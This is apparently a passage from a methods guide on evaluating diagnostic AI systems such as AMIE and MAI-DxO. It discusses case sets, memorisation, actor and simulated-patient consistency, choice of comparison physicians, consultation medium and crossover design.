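Steele knows that he brings up as much as an egg-cupful of phlegm and has had six or seven courses of antibiotics, whereas many real patients would say only that their chest has been bad for a while. Writers can make a case less tidy by having the patient forget things, leave out an embarrassing symptom or arrive with a wrong theory, such as Wilson's belief that her gallstones caused the pain.

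The best way to measure how much a clear presentation helps diagnosis is to write two cases of each disease, one textbook and one vague, and have the patient in both give the crucial facts if asked. If a system finds the disease in 90% of the textbook cases and 60% of the vague ones, those two figures are much more useful to a clinic than the 75% average.

Repeated diagnoses can also leave a set with less evidence than its size suggests. Of the 30 respiratory cases in the main AMIE set, 17 cover just four diseases, with five cases of tuberculosis and four each of asthma, COPD and pulmonary embolism. Common diseases should appear more than once, and four patients with pulmonary embolism are a good test if one has chest pain, another has a swollen leg and a third has only fainted. But if all four describe much the same symptoms and history, a system that gets one right will probably get the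 others right too.

Statisticians can estimate how much less. If each disease appears *m* times, and *r* is the correlation between results on cases of the same disease:

effective number of cases = actual number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

A set of 40 cases might cover ten diseases with four cases each. If *r* were 0.5, a value invented for this example, the set would give as much information as 40 ÷ 2.5, or 16, independent cases. The AMIE supplement lists only the diagnoses, so readers can't tell from it how much the stories differ. The researchers say that varied presentations of the same disease need further study.

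### Cases the model may have seen before

The British samples carry a 2015 copyright date, eight years before Google released PaLM 2. Nobody outside Google can check whether they were in the training data, but if they were, AMIE could have recognised a case instead of working it out.

The actors' answers would have made the cases easier to recognise. In the published script, Wilson has gallstones, found on a scan about five years ago, had a varicose vein operation 15 years ago and had pneumonia when she was 23. The actor gave AMIE all three facts in one message. None of them points to a heart problem, but a model that had memorised the case would recognise it from the combination.

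The 14 samples are only 9% of the set, so they can't have raised AMIE's overall accuracy by more than 9 percentage points, and probably raised it by much less. But they make up 14 of the 16 internal medicine cases, and internal medicine was one of only two specialties in which AMIE's lead was significant for lists of every length. That could be due to memorisation, or to the unusual diseases in these cases, which a language model may be better at recognising than a family doctor. The other specialty was respiratory medicine, whose cases came from the Canadian and Indian laboratories, so the British samples can't explain all of AMIE's advantage.

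Researchers can test for this by repeating the comparison without the published cases, which is simpler, or by changing a fact that should change the answer. If Wilson's pain came on after fatty meals and never with walking, a system that still put angina first might be remembering the original case. For new studies, the safest course is to write new packs and keep them private until the consultations are over.

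### Cases with pictures and documents

In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE that could ask for images and interpret them. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model with no extra medical training. A surrounding program kept a running summary of the patient and determined when AMIE should stop asking questions and present its diagnoses.

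OSCE organisations in Canada and India helped to develop 105 cases, each built around one of three kinds of material:

- photographs of skin conditions, which internet users had contributed to a public collection called SCIN
- electrocardiograms (ECGs, or heart tracings) from PTB-XL, a large public collection
- invented clinical documents, such as laboratory reports

The researchers chose skin photographs and ECGs whose diagnosis was ambiguous. Specialists then made sure the written history supplied what the image lacked, so that an interviewer needed both. Some cases were normal. For half of the ECG and document cases, the researchers photographed the material on a computer screen with a smartphone, since patients often send pictures of that quality.

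The rest of the study followed the first one closely, except that the actors could upload the images when asked. There were 19 physicians and 210 consultations, and three of the 18 specialist reviewers rated each consultation. The number of actors is unclear because Saab and colleagues give it as 25 in the abstract and 20 in the methods.

The specialists rated AMIE higher on 7 of 9 axes for handling images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other axes. AMIE also tended to describe what it saw. In one example, a patient sent photographs of an arm, and AMIE summarised them and connected them to the patient's earlier answers. The physician used the photographs to reach a diagnosis but didn't discuss them. The researchers suggest that such a description may reassure patients, because it confirms that the doctor has received the picture and is looking at the right part of it.

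An automatic grader scored AMIE's diagnoses as more accurate overall than the physicians' (P < 0.001). But the lead was statistically significant only for the cases with documents, which were the easiest for both AMIE and the physicians. For skin photographs and ECGs, AMIE's lead could be due to chance. The researchers cite the small number of cases of each kind.

When specialists rated an image's quality as low, both AMIE and the physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three less often, but the drop was significantly smaller for AMIE. That is encouraging for a service that depends on patients' own photographs. However, the quality ratings are the specialists' opinions, and images that look poor may also belong to harder cases. Testing the same ECG as a clean file and as a photograph of a screen would isolate the effect of quality.

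Specialists also noted when AMIE or a physician reported something that was not in the image. AMIE did not do this significantly more often than the physicians. Both made less accurate diagnoses when they made such errors, especially the physicians.

Both AMIE and the physicians were more accurate when they used the images properly, so the images mattered. The conversation mattered too, because the model did markedly worse in separate automated tests when it had only the image. But the histories are partly fiction. Writers composed them afterwards to fit the image and its diagnosis, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that the histories match what happened to the real person. A history written to fit will probably contain fewer contradictions than a real one. The researchers also picked ambiguous images, so the accuracy figures don't predict results for the ordinary rashes that patients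 photograph.

Both image collections are public, so the model may have seen them in training. The researchers also used them to develop and test the system. There is little sign that the model had memorised the answers for ECGs, since AMIE put the correct diagnosis first only 28% of the time in automated tests on PTB-XL.

### A checklist for judging a set of cases

1. Did doctors who had not written the cases reach the diagnoses in the answer key?
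2. Do the scripts separate what patients volunteer from what they reveal only when asked?
3. Does the ideal plan fit the setting? Advice for someone on a hospital ward may be wrong for someone at home.
4. How does the list of diagnoses compare with the clinic's own records for, say, the past 500 visits?
5. Are there enough well and non-urgent patients to measure false alarms, and does the study report that rate separately from missed cases?
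6. Which groups are missing, and can the clinic keep them away from the system until someone has tested it on them?
7. How many different diseases are there, and do patients with the same disease tell different stories?
8. How many patients are vague, mistaken about the cause or ill with more than one thing?
9. Could the model or its developers have seen the cases or images before, and does the result hold without those cases?
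10. If there are images, are they as poor as the ones patients send, and did the history come from the same person?

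## Preparing the people who play the patients

The script sets what the patient knows, but the actor decides how much to reveal in each message. Training should teach actors to make that decision the same way for every interviewer. Otherwise, differences in acting may account for part of the gap between the system and the physicians.

### What an actor has to learn

The script for Daniel Steele, the man coughing up blood, separates what he volunteers from what he reveals only if asked, but the actor still has to judge what counts as asking. He should clearly say that he has smoked since he was 17 if the question is "Do you smoke?" but not if it is "How are you today?" "Is there anything else I should know?" could go either way, and two actors will treat it differently unless their coach has told them how to answer. The coach can write next to each fact in the script what kind of question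 should lead the actor to reveal it.

The opening message needs the most care, because the actor gives it before the interviewer has asked anything. Actors should learn it word for word. They should also learn which symptoms the patient does not have, since a hesitant "I don't think so" about weight loss can lead an interviewer to look for cancer.

Interviewers will also ask about things that are not in the script. Suppose one asks Steele whether he keeps birds. If the actor replies that he has no information about that, the interviewer learns that birds don't matter in this case. If the actor says yes to make the character more interesting, he introduces another possible cause of lung disease. A safe rule is to give the most ordinary answer that fits the case, write it down and repeat it to the next interviewer who asks.

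Coaches can check consistency in rehearsal by interviewing the actor twice, once with short closed questions and once with long friendly ones. During the study, someone who did not coach the actor can compare a sample of transcripts with the script. That person should look for facts the actor got wrong, withheld despite a proper question, gave away too early or made up. A simple summary is:

accuracy of portrayal = (facts the actor gave correctly) ÷ (facts the interviewer's questions should have released)

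An actor can be accurate on most facts and still often give a faulty account. Suppose, for illustration, that an actor gets each fact right 95% of the time and the diagnosis depends on five facts. If the interviewer asks about all five and errors are independent, the actor gets all five right in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of consultations. Each case has two consultations, and both are free of errors in 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of cases. In the other 40%, at least one interviewer works from a faulty account. It therefore makes sense to report accuracy separately for the facts that decide the diagnosis.

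### One actor, two performances

The two printed consultations with Patricia Wilson, the AMIE patient with chest pain, allow a small check of this kind. The same actor played her both times.

| Fact | What the physician heard | What AMIE heard |
|---|---|---|
| The pain began while she was walking | Volunteered at the start | Nothing |
| She felt sick | Given when asked | Nothing; AMIE did not ask |
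| Her left arm felt heavy | Given when asked about other symptoms | Given when asked what the pain felt like |
| She has had gallstones | Nothing, despite a question about medical conditions | Given when asked about medical history |
| Her brother has high cholesterol | Volunteered along with her father's heart attack | Nothing, despite a question about heart disease in the family |

The second row reflects the interviewing, but the actor caused the difference in the first. Pain that comes on with walking points strongly to angina, and the actor told the physician about it unprompted but left it out of a shorter opening message to AMIE. On the gallstones, the actor's answers favored AMIE, although AMIE also asked the better question.

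None of this changed the result, since a heart problem was first on both lists. The physician ranked gallstone pain third without being told about the gallstones, while AMIE, which had been told about them, ranked gallbladder disease eighth. In a harder case, a missing fact like this could decide who gets the diagnosis right.

The crossover design gives AMIE and the physician the same case, but the actor may play it differently each time. Random slips will mostly cancel out over 159 cases and only make the comparison less precise, whereas a consistent difference would bias it. For instance, if actors typed fuller answers whenever they suspected they were talking to a machine, AMIE would benefit in every case.

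### How actors differ from patients

The ten Canadian actors played 77 patients and the ten Indian actors played 82, according to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. Each actor played about eight patients in 16 consultations on average, so one unusually articulate actor would affect about eight cases.

The researchers call the actors "lay participants", but they were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners. A resident who reads in a script that the pain came on with walking and that the left arm felt heavy knows that the cause is probably the heart, and knows which details the doctor needs. Wilson told AMIE that the heaviness seemed to "radiate" down her arm and ended the message with "I hope this provides a clearer picture of what I went through". The researchers acknowledge that the actors may have understood the clinical context better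 than patients usually do.

Clear accounts affect diagnostic accuracy most directly. They probably help both AMIE and the doctors, but not necessarily by the same amount. An experienced family doctor has years of practice at getting a usable story out of a confused patient, and that skill matters little when the account is already clear. AMIE's lead could therefore be smaller with real patients. It could also be larger, if patients open up more to a system that never seems rushed, and a study with actors can't show which is the case.

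Actors are also not ill or afraid. The researchers think this matters most for ratings of the patient's state of mind, such as whether the doctor put the patient at ease, and less for ratings of the doctor's behaviour, such as politeness. That seems right, because someone with no chest pain can tell whether a message is polite but can only guess whether it would have calmed a person who thought she was dying. The specialists' ratings of how well the interviewer responds to emotions have a related weakness, because the interviewer can respond only to emotions the actor remembers to show.

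Finally, the actor doesn't have to act on the advice. When AMIE urged Wilson to get an in-person assessment, she thanked it and said she would go promptly. A real patient whose pain had stopped two hours earlier might decide to wait because they had to collect a child from school or feared the bill. Specialists can judge whether the advice was right, but the actor's agreement is almost no evidence of whether a real patient would follow it.

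Researchers could reduce some of these differences fairly cheaply by hiring actors without medical training and describing the patient's experiences to them in everyday words. They could also roughly measure how much the training matters by having a medically trained actor and a layperson play the same 20 cases. The actors would still not be ill or frightened, as real patients may be.

### What a language model adds and loses as the patient

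A language model can play thousands of patients overnight, and researchers can change one trait while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. CRAFT-MD, a framework that Johri and colleagues published in 2025, tests medical models with simulated patients of this kind. In *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence*, Graham, Auger and colleagues argue that digital simulations are the quickest way to find out whether a system can build rapport, extract the relevant information and cope with the noise of real consultations.

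It is difficult to keep a simulated patient from revealing too much at once. The AMIE supplement includes a simulated conversation from AMIE's training in which AMIE also plays the patient, a 55-year-old data entry clerk with carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve at the wrist. When asked only how the doctor can help, the patient gives her age, describes the numbness and says how long it has lasted. She also says that it wakes her at night, that the pain travels up her forearm, and that typing and gripping make it worse. This one message contains nearly the whole case, so the doctor has little left to find out.

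The simulated patient also made things up. The written case doesn't mention weakness, but when the doctor asked about it, the patient said she had been dropping things, another typical sign of carpal tunnel syndrome. A model given the diagnosis can easily invent symptoms that fit it, and each one makes the case easier to diagnose. In a second run of the same case, the patient added a multivitamin and a fish oil supplement to her list of medicines. Those additions are harmless, but they show that even a model working from a fixed script can change the patient's details between runs.

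Researchers can limit both problems by telling the model to answer only what the doctor asks, as Ravenda and colleagues did, but the patient may then say unnaturally little. Human actors make similar mistakes, but a coach can correct them in rehearsal, and 20 actors will not all make the same ones, whereas a flaw in a prompt affects every conversation.

### Seven personalities

The AMIE researchers used simulated patients for tests that their actors could not do. One test ran each case with seven patient personalities, and AMIE did worst with patients who spoke poor English. The test took 1,113 conversations, which would have been about 56 for each of the study's 20 actors.

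A short instruction defined each personality. The baseline patient was kind, helpful and honest. The patient with poor English had arrived in the United States a couple of weeks earlier, could not explain the condition properly and did not know the English names of most diseases. The exaggerator had excellent insurance and wanted a complete check-up. Of the other four, one worried about unlikely illnesses, one wandered off topic, one swore at the doctor and one took offence at the questions.

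The researchers scored the lists by a stricter standard, which required the correct diagnosis, and a looser one, which also accepted the reasonable alternatives. The table shows where AMIE did significantly worse than it had with the baseline patient.

| Personality | Correct diagnosis required | Alternatives accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Poor English | At every *k* | At every *k* |
| Exaggerator | At every *k* | First two positions only |
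| Easily offended | At every *k* | First position only |
| Angry and rude | First three positions | First two positions |
| Worrier | Never | Never |
| Talkative | Never | Never |

When reasonable alternative diagnoses were counted as correct, AMIE's longer lists were not significantly less accurate for patients who exaggerated or were easily offended. But when patients spoke poor English, even a list of ten diagnoses was significantly less accurate. This is a serious concern for a service meant to widen access to care, because people who struggle with the local language are among those who most need it.

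The other results need more caution. The talkative patient was instructed never to lie about symptoms or contradict itself, so the test shows only that AMIE can pick out the relevant facts from chatter. A patient who exaggerates changes the case, because a doctor who hears about crushing pain that the original patient never had may reason correctly in suspecting something worse and still be marked wrong. None of the seven personalities forgot things, hid something embarrassing or misunderstood a question.

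The researchers ran this test only on AMIE, and physicians might have lost as much accuracy, or more, with the same patients. The simulator was an extension of the one used to train AMIE, so AMIE had already practised on patients much like the baseline one. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from AMIE being less familiar with the other patients.

### Microsoft's test without an actor

Microsoft's researchers removed the patient almost entirely. They tested a system called MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, on difficult published cases, and *Science* published the study in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask, which tests to order and what to make of the results. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

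| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The interviewer starts with a summary of two or three sentences and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and releases a finding only on request. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, the Gatekeeper refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. It reveals a finding that proves the diagnosis only when the interviewer orders the exact test for it.

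In pilot studies, many requests were for details missing from the published case. The Gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", which led interviewers to think they were on the wrong track and discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry. The researchers then had it invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. An actor who is asked about birds when the script doesn't mention them can do much the same.

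The Gatekeeper knows the diagnosis and may invent results that hint at it. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 responses, some real and some invented. The physicians flagged eight (1.6%) as possibly inappropriate and agreed after discussion that none had given the diagnosis away. Studies with simulated patients should copy this check for leaks, but the physicians did not judge whether the responses sounded like a patient talking. Instead of imitating a patient's speech, the Gatekeeper answers questions about the patient's history in clinical language, like a medical record.

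The benchmark that Nori, Daswani and colleagues released to other researchers in *SDBench* keeps this design. It is a strong test of how well a system chooses questions and tests and interprets the results, and MAI-DxO has a large lead in those skills. It does not test whether the system can get a history from someone who is frightened or confused, or explain a result so that the person acts on it. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned.

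### The Oxford study: members of the public and simulated users

The randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured how much an untrained person can change the result. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could explain them.

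The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later had a language model play the participants.

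| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Members of the public with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

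In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. The rate fell partly because people left things out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

The larger loss, of at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned the right condition. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were not good at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

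This second loss would not show up in the AMIE results, because Tu and colleagues scored the list that AMIE wrote on its form, not what the actor understood from the conversation. Evaluators could simply ask each actor after the conversation, before any debriefing, what the patient probably has, what the patient should do next, and by when. Lay actors would be better for this, because a medical student may know the answer from the script.

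The simulated users reproduced a little over half of the fall in naming conditions, but none of the fall in choosing the right action. They also varied far too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none. Ten attempts that agree give little more information than one, so on this measure the 300 simulated conversations gave little more information than 30 would have.

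Developers use simulated patients largely to find out which cases go wrong, and the simulation did poorly at this. Bean and colleagues fitted a line through the scores for each model's ten scenarios. If simulated users predicted people's scores perfectly, a scenario that scored 10 points higher with simulated users would also score 10 points higher with people, and the slope would be 1. For choosing the right action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, there was no useful relationship, with slopes between −0.17 and −0.01.

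With only ten scenarios per model, these slopes are imprecise. One has a margin of error of 0.51, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The researchers also tried only one fairly simple kind of simulated user. One that forgets and misunderstands might do better, but its developers would have to test it and real people on the same scenarios to show that it predicts what people do. Until then, simulated patients are useful for finding faults, but a good score with them is weak evidence of safety.

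The human results have limits too, since the participants were not ill either. They earned £2.25 for working from a written scenario, and someone with a real headache might try harder or think less clearly. The models date from 2024, and far better ones now exist. They were general-purpose chatbots that mostly answered what people typed, whereas AMIE was trained to conduct an interview. A system that asks good questions should recover some of what people leave out. People may still misunderstand or ignore its advice, and stronger medical knowledge alone may not change that much. The Oxford participants had the facts of the case in writing and still lost most of the benefit of models that could name a relevant condition 95% of the time.

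## Choosing the comparison physicians, the medium and the blinding

Whether a system does better than physicians depends on the physicians as much as on the system. Different physicians, or the same ones with more practice, time or tools, could change the result even if the system stayed the same.

The right comparison is the care patients would get without the system. If a clinic wants a system to take over interviews from its experienced family doctors, the study needs experienced family doctors who work as they normally do. If local people wait three weeks for an appointment, the realistic alternative may be a nurse on the telephone or an internet search, which most of the control group in the Oxford study used. A system could be worse than a good doctor but still better than a three-week wait, and one that beats doctors who are using an unfamiliar chat window could still be worse than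 the clinic's existing service.

### Which physicians

Google and its partners have compared AMIE with several kinds of clinician. The 20 primary care physicians in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* typed their consultations. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, added nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients with varying supervision by a doctor. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, the physicians could see and hear the patient. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, conducted at a clinic in Boston, compared AMIE with the clinicians whom real patients had come to see.

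| Study | Clinicians | Years in practice | How they consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AMIE study | 20 PCPs | Median 7 | Text chat |
| Guardrailed AMIE | 20 PCPs, 10 nurse practitioners, 10 physician assistants | Medians 4.5, 8 and 6 | Text chat, without giving a diagnosis or advice |
| Video AMIE | 10 PCPs | Mean 4.5 | Video call with their own cameras off |
| Boston clinic | The patients' own clinicians | Mixed | In person or by telehealth |

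The study uses "PCP" for clinicians with different training. Of the 100 Boston patients, 62 had appointments with fully qualified physicians, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners.

The Boston clinicians also had more information than AMIE. They could examine the patient, read the medical record and look at AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the chat. The researchers acknowledge that this favoured the clinicians. Reviewers found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, even though the clinicians had this advantage. The comparison is still the most useful one for that clinic, because its doctors will always have the record and the examination room.

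The number of physicians matters as well as their type. In the video study, ten physicians handled 100 cases, or ten each on average, and put the correct diagnosis first in 77% of them. Nine physicians at 80% and one at 50% would produce that average. The study calculated its confidence intervals by resampling cases, not physicians, so the intervals don't account for how much the result might vary with a different ten physicians.

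The formula for repeated diagnoses also gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost when each physician handles several cases. If results from the same physician have a correlation of 0.1, a value invented for this example, 100 cases split evenly among ten physicians give about as much information on physicians in general as 100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 53, independent cases. Researchers can reduce this loss cheaply by recruiting more physicians for fewer cases each, and they should publish each physician's score.

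### The same chat window for both

Primary care physicians (PCPs) seldom diagnose patients by live text chat. They use written messages mostly for tasks such as repeat prescriptions and test results, and are more used to taking a history by telephone or video. In the first AMIE study, the PCPs had only two pilot sessions to practice, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated text chats.

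The researchers defend using text chat because it gave AMIE and the physicians the same medium, which they consider fair, and because it is how most people already use language models. They concede that the study does not show how well physicians diagnose in ordinary practice, including telemedicine, and that the lack of voice and visual cues may have put the physicians at an unfair disadvantage.

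The defence works for a company that plans to offer consultations by text chat and must choose between AMIE and doctors, because it needs to know how both perform in text chat. Even then, the doctors it employed would soon have done hundreds of chats. A clinic whose doctors see patients in person learns much less from the comparison, because the doctors in the study could not use skills that the clinic's doctors use every day.

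Researchers can check how much practice matters by giving physicians more of it. If their scores are still rising after 20 practice consultations, the comparison started too early. Researchers can also compare each physician's first few cases in the study with the last few to see whether scores rose.

### A rule designed for an AI system

Vedadi and colleagues tested a version of AMIE that may not give patients individual medical advice. It can ask questions and explain what happens next, but it can't tell the patient what is probably wrong or what to do about it. An overseeing physician makes those decisions later, so nobody has to watch the conversation live.

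The system, guardrailed AMIE, runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One component interviews the patient, first broadly and then with questions that test its provisional diagnoses. Before each message goes out, another component checks it for advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. After the interview, the system writes a standard medical note, with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The overseeing physician reads the note and message alongside the transcript, edits them, and sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

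The study used 60 scenarios. Under British guidance, physician assistants are expected to handle half of the conditions on their own, but not the other half. Actors played each scenario once with AMIE, once with a primary care physician (PCP) who had little experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule as AMIE and write the same kind of note. Twenty PCPs with more experience acted as overseers without being told who had conducted each interview, and 19 other PCPs rated the results.

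| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | PCPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct, according to an automatic grader | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE also covered more of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed for each case (64.2%) than the two groups of clinicians did (40.0% and 51.7%), and the actors preferred it too.

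The PCPs' results are the best reason to doubt that the comparison was fair. PCPs have longer medical training than nurse practitioners and physician assistants, yet they did worse on most measures. The researchers suggest that the rule may have hindered them. Medical students learn to form a diagnosis as they take the history, and PCPs are used to telling patients what they think. Nursing courses put more emphasis on a full account of the patient's history and experience. One PCP told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that they would order blood tests to adjust the dose of her medicine. This would be acceptable in ordinary practice, but the overseer had not yet approved the plan.

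The size of AMIE's lead also depends on the comparison group. On the first diagnosis, AMIE was 28 percentage points ahead of the PCPs but 18 ahead of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The 28-point figure is accurate but gives a poor idea of how AMIE compares with doctors at work.

The same rule also did not burden AMIE and the clinicians equally. AMIE had a separate component to catch forbidden advice before the patient saw it, while the clinicians had only written instructions and no special training. Vedadi and colleagues say that the workflow was built around AI and unfamiliar to clinicians, and that the study probably underestimates the clinicians' performance.

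The comparison is a reasonable test of who should interview patients without giving advice, and the results suggest that AMIE suits that role better than clinicians who are new to it. To test whether a health service should create the role at all, the study would also need a group of PCPs who see the same 60 patients in their usual way and make their own decisions. Without that group, the study can't show whether AMIE plus an overseer is better than a single doctor.

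The reported time saving has a similar weakness. Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation in the first AMIE study, but typing makes text consultations slow. If a text consultation took, for illustration, 15 minutes, oversight would take nine, which is about as long as physicians in the video study needed for the whole conversation (9.3 minutes on average).

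The overseers did not reliably improve the results. Their edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios, and the reviewers thought their edits to the patient message were inappropriate in 43.3% of cases. The overseers had no training in the task, could not contact the patient, and found the work tiring, partly because AMIE's notes were long. A clinic that relies on a doctor to catch the system's errors should test the two together, with doctors who have practised overseeing it.

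### Video, with the physicians' cameras off

The August 2026 video study let physicians work in a more familiar way. It had 100 scenarios and compared three arms: AMIE by video, AMIE by text and physicians by video. The 15 professional actors both described and demonstrated symptoms. The researchers chose the ten physicians partly for their experience in urgent care or telemedicine, and all had taken part in a 20-scenario pilot. The reviewers were 20 other PCPs with an average of 15 years in practice.

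AMIE had no face on the screen, so the researchers asked the physicians to turn their cameras off. The physicians could still see the actors, but the actors could only hear them. AMIE used one component to talk, one to plan the consultation and one to watch and listen for signs of illness.

The reviewers scored each consultation against a checklist written for that case. The table shows the average share of points.

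| | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Physicians, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Observation and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Diagnosis and reasoning | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment plan | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Overall | 83% | 75% | 68% |

AMIE's lead over physicians consulting by video was statistically significant in every row. AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's first three in 98% of cases and the physicians' in 90%, a smaller gap that could be due to chance.

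The largest gap was in observation and examination. AMIE often asked patients to move a joint or press on their abdomen, while the physicians mostly asked questions. The researchers suggest that physicians habitually leave the examination for an in-person visit. They also say nobody has established how often these extra manoeuvres help with the diagnosis, so AMIE may have earned some of its points for work that a sensible doctor would skip. AMIE also made mistakes with the manoeuvres. When one patient moved the left knee instead of the right, AMIE did not notice.

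Like the first AMIE study, this study found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians on two safety-related axes, escalation advice and confabulation. Reviewers approved of the escalation advice in 91% of AMIE's video consultations and 83% of the physicians', and found no confabulation in 93% of each.

The actors rated AMIE significantly higher than the physicians on only two of 26 axes, assessing the patient's condition and explaining it, compared with 25 of 26 in the first study, where everybody typed. The physicians averaged higher for building rapport (82% against 81%), building a partnership (74% against 66%) and interest in the patient as a person (77% against 67%). According to the later study's abstract, the actors preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership, but neither difference was statistically significant.

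The physicians might have done better still with their cameras on. The researchers acknowledge that facial expression and eye contact help build trust, and one actor said in an interview that not seeing the provider's face made it hard to connect. Turning off the cameras kept appearance out of the comparison, but it also removed an advantage that physicians have in a normal video call and that AMIE lacked.

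### How much the medium changes the result

The pilot for the video study gives the most direct evidence on this. In each of 20 scenarios, the same actor consulted AMIE by text, audio and video, and a different physician in each medium. An automatic grader then scored all six consultations against the checklists.

| | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, overall | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |
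| Physicians, overall | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| AMIE's lead | 16.8 points | 7.0 points | 10.8 points |
| AMIE, history-taking | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Physicians, history-taking | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| AMIE's lead | 20.8 points | 0.8 points | 9.2 points |

AMIE's overall lead shrank by more than half when the physicians could talk instead of type, and its lead in history-taking almost vanished. AMIE did about equally well by text and audio, so much of its lead in text seems to come from physicians doing worse when they type. The first AMIE study's results may therefore apply less to doctors who speak to their patients.

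These figures are imprecise. With 20 scenarios, the 95% interval for the physicians' overall score runs from 48.5% to 62.5% by text and from 60.5% to 73.0% by audio. Some of the difference could also come from which physician did which consultation. The automatic grader was a Gemini model, like AMIE, but any bias towards AMIE would probably affect all three media, so it can't easily explain why AMIE's lead shrank.

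The main study had no arm in which physicians typed, so it can't confirm this result. In that study, physicians by video averaged higher than AMIE by text on 15 of the actors' 26 axes, lower on eight and the same on three. The researchers did not test these differences for significance. Still, this comparison is the relevant one for a clinic thinking of replacing video calls with an AI text chat, and it is far less favourable to AMIE than one in which both type.

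Video helped AMIE mainly with the examination. AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first about as often by video (91% of cases) as by text (90%). The one checklist the study prints gives observation and examination 4 of 20 marks. At that weight, AMIE's 33-point gain in that category would account for 6.6 points of its 8-point overall gain. The actors found video easier to use than text (88% against 71%) and felt better understood, although they said they would choose text for sensitive subjects or on a train.

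Video may matter more for real patients than it did in this study, because the researchers wrote only cases that could be solved by text and left out signs that actors can't produce. In separate automated tests on video clips, AMIE scored only 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary eye movement that can point to a disorder of the brain or inner ear. Actors can't produce nystagmus on request, so a study with actors would not reveal this weakness.

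### Crossover and random order

Giving everyone the same simulated patients, as a crossover study does, makes the comparison more precise as well as fairer. Take an invented study with 100 cases:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 70 | 14 |
| System wrong | 6 | 10 |

The system is right in 84 of the 100 cases and the physician in 76. Both are right or both are wrong in 80 cases, so only the other 20 help determine which is better. The system is right in 14 of those and the physician in 6. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time. Using the same patients for both still makes the comparison more precise. The margin of error on the 8-point lead is about 9 points, and it would be about 11 if the system and the physicians had each seen 100 different patients.

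Randomizing the order of consultations matters because actors may tell the story better the second time. If this added 4 points to the second score and the physician always went first, it would inflate the system's score by 4 points. With a random order, each benefits about half the time. A study with three arms has six possible orders, and researchers can use each equally often instead of leaving the balance to chance.

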